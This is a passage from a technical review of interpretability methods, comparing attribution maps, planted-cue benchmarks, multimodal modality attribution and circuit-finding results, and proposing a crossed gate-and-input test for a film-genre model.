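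The object's location is not always the right reference either. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced the effects of individual image tokens and found that those with large effects often lay outside the target region. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped the tokens of a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, but this did not reliably change which colour the model named. Also swapping the background strips around the squares changed the answer immediately, so information about left and right was spread over background tokens. A map that highlighted the background would look wrong to a person but could accurately show where the model keeps this information. Such a map would not establish that the model relies on a spurious background cue.

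Agarwal mainly objects to separate maps for each modality. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia solely from the word "cough" in a patient's notes. A heatmap of the chest X-ray can still highlight the lungs, and a doctor may conclude that the model used them. This can happen because software often scales the colours within each map, so the brightest region looks important even if its effect is negligible. Reporting the effects of the X-ray and the notes in the same unit, such as nats, would show the difference. Reporting their interaction would also help, since separate scores cannot show whether the model combined the two.

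### The case for using attribution

These methods take little compute, which is a good reason to use them, but the advantage shrinks for long answers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) notes that the more faithful methods scale poorly when a model writes thousands of words and each word needs its own map. It instead estimates the maps from attention weights the model has already stored. Attention weights may therefore be a useful input to an explanation even where the raw weights are misleading.

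Attribution also covers the whole input, whereas a removal test covers only the cues someone thought to remove. The edits in *GUIDE* change a poster's colours and mask its faces, so they would not reveal that a model relies on a distributor's logo in the corner. An attribution map gives the logo a score even if nobody suspected it.

That makes attribution a reasonable source of hypotheses. If a map highlights the title of a horror poster, researchers can redraw the same words in a neutral typeface, then put different words in the original typeface, and compare the log-probabilities. If neither edit has an effect, they have wasted only a few runs. A cue that the map misses is a more serious problem, because nobody will test it. Researchers should also edit some regions with low scores, and they can use planted shortcuts to estimate how often a method misses an important cue.

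## Comparing the measures where the right answer is known

Researchers can judge a measure of dependence only if they already know what the model depends on. One way to know this is to add an artificial cue, such as a small coloured square, to the training images of one class and train a model on the full dataset. Researchers then train a second model on images where the square is missing or appears equally often in every class. If the first model's predictions follow the square and the second's do not, a good measure should give the square a high score in the first model and a low score in the second.

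A model may not use a planted cue, as Goyal and colleagues found with their coloured bars. Researchers therefore have to check first whether the model uses it, usually by adding the cue to new inputs or removing it. Because this check also edits the input, the design cannot independently validate input-removal tests, but it can show whether gate gradients, ablation and attribution agree with them.

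### Post hoc explanations and planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues (a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. To measure a model's reliance on a cue, they took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class. They then added the cue and calculated the share of these images that the model now assigned to that class. They called a model "spurious" if this share was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

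They then compared each model's attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. The similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for images with the tag:

| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
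| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. For dogs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal better in the model that didn't use the tag than in the model that did. Someone who tested only the spurious models would have concluded that all four methods work. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the dependence, even in the spurious models.

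An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images of hands, the maps of the spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35–0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the engineer would not detect the problem from the maps. The lower figures are hard to interpret. They indicate only weak similarity on the paper's own scale, but the maps of two normal models trained separately might differ just as much.

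The team also asked 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among those not warned about spurious cues, the median rating of the spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, knew about the possible cues and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defined in advance.

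*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposed a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. Both papers could be right, since two sets of maps may differ measurably even if a person notices nothing suspicious in either.

#### Degrees of reliance

The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.85 leave out every model that uses a cue moderately. More recent experiments vary the strength of the cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a block of solid colour, a different colour for each class, in 0% to 100% of the training images in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a separate classifier at each rate. As classifiers come to depend on the block, their accuracy on images without it should fall, and so should the importance that an attribution method assigns to real concepts. The correlation between this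 accuracy and this importance was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. The reported p-values are plausible if the correlation was calculated from all eleven classifiers, but not if it was calculated from only the four rates that the paper mentions when describing it.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with dogs, ships and cars. A model that learned to associate a patch with dogs should label a ship as a dog when the image contains the patch. As the patch became more common in training, more of the most important 10% of pixels fell inside it.

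Such results show that a score can rank models by how much they rely on a cue, but they do not provide a threshold for judging a single model. A compact block of colour is also easy to detect, and a method that finds it may still miss a film poster's overall palette, just as the methods in the earlier study missed the blur.

### Known answers in multimodal models

Hasić and colleagues built multimodal classifiers whose task determines which input they must use. Each example paired a picture of a handwritten digit with a text containing a number. One classifier had to name the digit in the picture, and another had to name the number in the text. Because the digit and the number were chosen independently, a classifier with high accuracy must be using the right input. Accuracy was 95.4% for the digit and 100% for the number.

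The table shows how much of the total importance each method assigned to the image, and how often it ranked the right modality first:

| Method | Image share, image task | Image share, text task | Right modality, image task | Right modality, text task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 83.9% | 77.3% | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 51.6% | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 97.0% |
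| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 87.7% | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |

Input × gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for individual inputs. Both gave more importance to the image even when the classifier needed only the text. MM-SHAP gave more importance to the text even when the classifier needed only the image. Input × gradient would have looked excellent if tested only on the image classifier, but a method that always ranked the image first would have done even better.

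All five methods gave the image a larger share in the classifier that used it, so even the weaker methods provided some information about reliance. But a share above 50% did not reliably mean that the image mattered more. This is a good reason to compare the same feature group across models or instructions, and to be cautious about comparing different groups within one model. InterSHAP and counterfactual modality attribution, the two methods with perfect scores, both report the interaction between image and text separately.

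In a second test, the team planted cues that were only occasionally useful. A 3 × 3-pixel marker in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line of text naming a site indicated the label in another 2%. The hospital mark described earlier appeared in 6% of the chest X-ray studies. When the cue contradicted the other evidence, the classifiers followed the corner marker in 83% of cases, the line of text in 77% and the hospital mark in 97%.

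The team then used each method's scores to flag predictions with an unusual pattern of reliance. Counterfactual modality attribution separated predictions that followed a cue from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and InterSHAP did about as well, but MM-SHAP did worse than chance. At one threshold, counterfactual modality attribution flagged every prediction that followed an image cue and 74% of those that followed the text cue, with no false alarms. These figures come from at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray studies per group, so the false-alarm rate in a large collection could be well above zero. Because the approach is designed to detect unusual reliance, it would probably miss a cue that influences most predictions, as poster colour might.

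#### The missing test of gate gradients

None of these experiments tested a gate. Chung and colleagues used proxy labels instead of a planted cue, and no published study appears to have validated gate gradients with a planted cue in a multimodal model. Researchers could run such a study by adding a small marker to film posters so that it predicts genre to a different degree in each of several training sets. They would then train a FiLoRA model on each set, measure how often adding the marker changes the prediction, and check whether the appearance group's gate RS rises with that rate.

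Even a good result would have limits, because a new marker is the most favourable case for gate RS. The frozen weights have never associated the marker with a genre, so the model has to learn the connection through its gated updates. Gate RS misses any link between dark posters and horror that the frozen weights already contain.

### Known circuits in language models

Mechanistic interpretability also has tests with known answers, though they concern components instead of cues. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present *MIB*, a benchmark of methods for finding a *circuit*, the set of components and connections that a language model uses for a task. For one test, they trained a model to use a circuit they had specified to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection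 from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking (average of three) | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching (one gradient) | 0.73–0.78 |
| Learned gates on connections | 0.74 |
| Gradients averaged along a path | 0.71–0.81 |

Surprisingly, exact patching did worst, even though attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they used fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several together. Too few examples would normally push the score towards 0.5, not below it, so the second reason or some other systematic problem probably contributed.

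This result comes from one small model, so it doesn't show that gradients are generally better than interventions. For models whose circuit is unknown, the benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked connections, gives the others the values they would have on a different input, and measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes. Exact patching had the lowest error on GPT-2, at 0.02. On a Qwen model, its error was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for a single gradient and 0.02 for gradients averaged over five steps between two inputs. Averaging along a path also helped in the earlier film example.

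The other half of the benchmark is closer to the question about plots and posters, because it tests whether a component represents a particular concept. In one task, adding two-digit numbers, the concept is the carried 1. If a set of internal features represents the carry, copying those features from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25, which has one, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method, which learns its features from examples of the concept, gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases at its best layer in Llama 3.1. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better on the benchmark than ordinary neurons.

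Confirming a prediction this specific is much stronger evidence than a drop in log-probability, because damaging the component would rarely produce exactly 32. The equivalent test for posters would be to copy the supposed colour features from a pastel comedy poster into a run on a horror film, and predict which genre gains probability and by how much.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up competition in which one team found that the estimated effect of some connections was positive on some samples and negative on others. The team repeatedly resampled the data and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. Together with two other changes to how the team selected connections, this matched or slightly improved on the best earlier errors in several tests, but in one test with Llama 3.1 the error was 0.45, against 0.09 for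 the best existing method. Gate RS does not allow this check because it discards the sign.

### When two spuriousness scores disagree

Most researchers want to test existing models, which have no planted answer, but they can still check whether two reasonable measures agree. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) did this in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* for image classifiers that divide each picture into 196 patches, or tokens.

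Their token-based method deletes one token at a time and records how far the probability of the right class falls. Deleting a token leaves no black square behind, because these models can process a shorter list of tokens. With Δ for the fall in probability, the method then compares the tokens outside the object with those inside it:

- average score = mean Δ outside the object / mean Δ inside it
- maximum score = largest Δ outside the object / largest Δ inside it

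The mask-based score follows the approach of Singla and Feizi. It adds noise to the whole core region in one run and to everything else in another:

noise score = Δ with noise outside the core region / Δ with noise inside it

For all three scores, a value above 1 indicates that the prediction depends more on what lies outside the object. Kang and colleagues calculated them for 4,375 images from 20 classes and sorted the images into four quadrants:

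| Quadrant | Token-based score | Noise score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | above 1 | above 1 | both indicate spurious reliance |
| II | 1 or below | above 1 | only noise indicates it |
| III | 1 or below | 1 or below | neither indicates it |
| IV | above 1 | 1 or below | only token removal indicates it |

The share of images in quadrants II and IV, where the methods disagree, depended on how the model had been trained. DINO and MAE both train models without labels.

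| Token-based score | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.5% | 20.5% | 34.2% |
| Maximum | 37.1% | 22.7% | 33.0% |

Kang and colleagues describe this as broadly consistent and say the disagreements reflect complementary strengths. But the agreement may be less impressive than it looks, because if each method flagged 20% of images at random, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them, which is more than the observed agreement for the supervised model. Judging the result requires the number of images in each quadrant as well as the two totals.

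The measures disagree partly because of how they are defined. Suppose an object covers 46 tokens, the background covers 150, and every token matters equally. The background-to-object ratio is 1 for the average token score but about 3.3 for the noise score if the effects add up, because noise in the background affects more than three times as many tokens. Deleting single tokens can also miss the model's dependence on water that fills half the picture, because the remaining water provides the same information. Deleting a watermark's most important token may make it unreadable even when mild noise does not.

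Ratios are also unreliable when the denominator is small or negative. If noise in the background lowers the probability by 0.20, while noise in the object raises it by 0.01, the noise score is 0.20/(−0.01) = −20. That score counts as "1 or below", although the background matters more. Reporting the two changes separately, in nats, would avoid the problem.

Using attention weights in place of token removal takes less computation, but the results were also inconsistent. When Kang and colleagues made this substitution, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.59–0.83 for DINO, but only 0.17–0.31 for the supervised model, which has the same architecture. A check on one model may not carry over to another. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the token-based scores against known spurious correlations. Without such a test, a disagreement between scores shows that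 at least one is misleading for the purpose, but not which one.

### Crossing the gate with the evidence

Gate RS and input RS can disagree in the same way, because gate RS measures the effect of a small change to a pathway with the poster held fixed, while input RS measures the effect of changing the poster with the pathway's weights held fixed. If both are high, the answer depends on the pathway and on the poster, but the pathway may be processing something other than the poster.

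A crossed test changes both. Researchers run the model on the same film four times, with the appearance gate open or closed and the poster's colours present or removed. These invented log-probabilities of "horror" illustrate two possible results:

| Gate | Colours | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | present | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| open | removed | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| closed | present | −0.7 | −0.7 |
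| closed | removed | −0.8 | −1.5 |

In both models, removing the colours raises the loss by 0.8 nats when the gate is open, and closing the gate raises it by 0.5 nats when the colours are present. Testing one change at a time therefore cannot distinguish the models. The fourth run makes both changes and shows that, with the gate closed, removing the colours raises the loss by only 0.1 nats in model A but by 0.8 nats in model B.

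The interaction is the difference between the two costs of removal:

interaction = (cost with gate open) − (cost with gate closed)

The difference is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 nats for model A and zero for model B. In model A, seven eighths of the effect of colour depends on the gate being open. In model B, the pathway and the colours both matter, but independently. The calculation has the same form as the image–text interaction that Hasić and colleagues use, except that one of the two changes is made inside the model.

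Model A also shows why the signs matter. Once the colours are gone, closing the gate raises the log-probability from −1.0 to −0.8, perhaps because the pathway treats a colourless poster as evidence against horror. Closing the gate therefore lowers the log-probability by 0.5 with the colours and raises it by 0.2 without them, so the interaction is again 0.7, from 0.5 − (−0.2). Absolute values would give 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Published averages of gate RS and input RS cannot be combined into an interaction, because both discard the sign.

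The interaction shows that the model's use of colour depends on the pathway. The pathway might carry the colour information or only let another component read it. To find out which, researchers can leave the gate open, remove the colours, and restore only the pathway's original output. If the log-probability recovers, the pathway's output carries information that the model uses.

#### Saturation and redundancy

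Saturation can create an interaction in the loss even when two effects simply add up in the margin. Suppose there are two genres, the margin for "horror" is 5, and removing the colours and closing the gate each independently subtract 3 from it. Removing the colours raises the loss by 0.12 nats with the gate open, when the margin falls from 5 to 2, and by 1.19 nats with the gate closed, when it falls from 2 to −1. The interaction is therefore −1.07 nats.

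With two labels, this curvature cannot explain a positive interaction like model A's when both changes lower the margin, but a different kind of saturation can. Closing the gate in model A lowers the probability of "horror" from 0.82 to 0.50, the same probability a model would give if it were guessing between two genres. If closing the gate has damaged the model so badly that it is guessing, removing any evidence will have little further effect.

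Researchers can test for this by removing the plot with the gate open and again with it closed. If the plot matters about as much in both cases, the gate selectively affects the use of colour. If the plot also stops mattering when the gate is closed, the positive interaction probably reflects general damage. Partly closing the gate, for example to 0.8 and 0.6, would show whether the interaction develops before the model's accuracy falls to chance.

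Redundancy can hide a real connection. If the frozen weights and the appearance update both carry the poster's colours, and either is enough, closing the gate has no effect. Removing the colours then lowers performance by 0.8 nats whether the gate is open or closed, so the interaction is zero even though the pathway carries the evidence. Self-repair can also hide a connection. If the model can use the plot in place of the colours, removing the colours may not lower performance with the gate open or closed, so the test should also be run with the plot removed.

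With *GUIDE*, whose gates can react to the edit, researchers would need to hold the gates at the chosen values in all four runs.

### Controls for the crossed test

A single interaction of 0.7 nats means little without comparisons. One comparison is a random group of updates, as in FiLoRA's grouping control, chosen so that switching it off worsens the prediction for the intact film by about 0.5 nats, the same as switching off the appearance group. If the random group also gives an interaction of 0.6, only about 0.1 is specific to the appearance group. Another comparison is a harmless edit to the input. Cropping the poster slightly while keeping its palette should produce almost no interaction with the appearance gate.

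Testing every gate against every kind of evidence is more informative. With four gates and four edits, plus "no gate closed" and "no edit", this takes 5 × 5 = 25 forward passes per film, or 25,000 for 1,000 films, which is feasible for a few groups but not for every attention head. If the groups are named accurately, the interaction should be large when the appearance gate is closed and the film's appearance is edited, and small when the same gate is closed and the plot is edited.

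Researchers should also repeat the training from several random seeds. Testing 1,000 films gives a precise average for one model, but another training run could distribute the same evidence differently among the gates. Hasić and colleagues' error ranges for their attribution scores come from repeating the explanation method three times, so they do not measure variation between training runs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most attribution studies go image by image without a statistical test for the whole dataset. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the rankings of three models with permutation tests.

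Results also need to be split by subgroup, because a cue's helpful and misleading effects can cancel in an average. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, examines cases where the cue points to the wrong label. Applied to films, it would compare how often the model predicts "horror" for non-horror films with dark posters and for those without. A gap, such as 30% against 12%, suggests that the model relies on dark posters, but differences in plot could also explain it. *UNMASK* therefore uses the comparison only to decide which cues to test with edited inputs. The crossed test would be most useful on non-horror films with dark posters, because their posters and plots support different answers.
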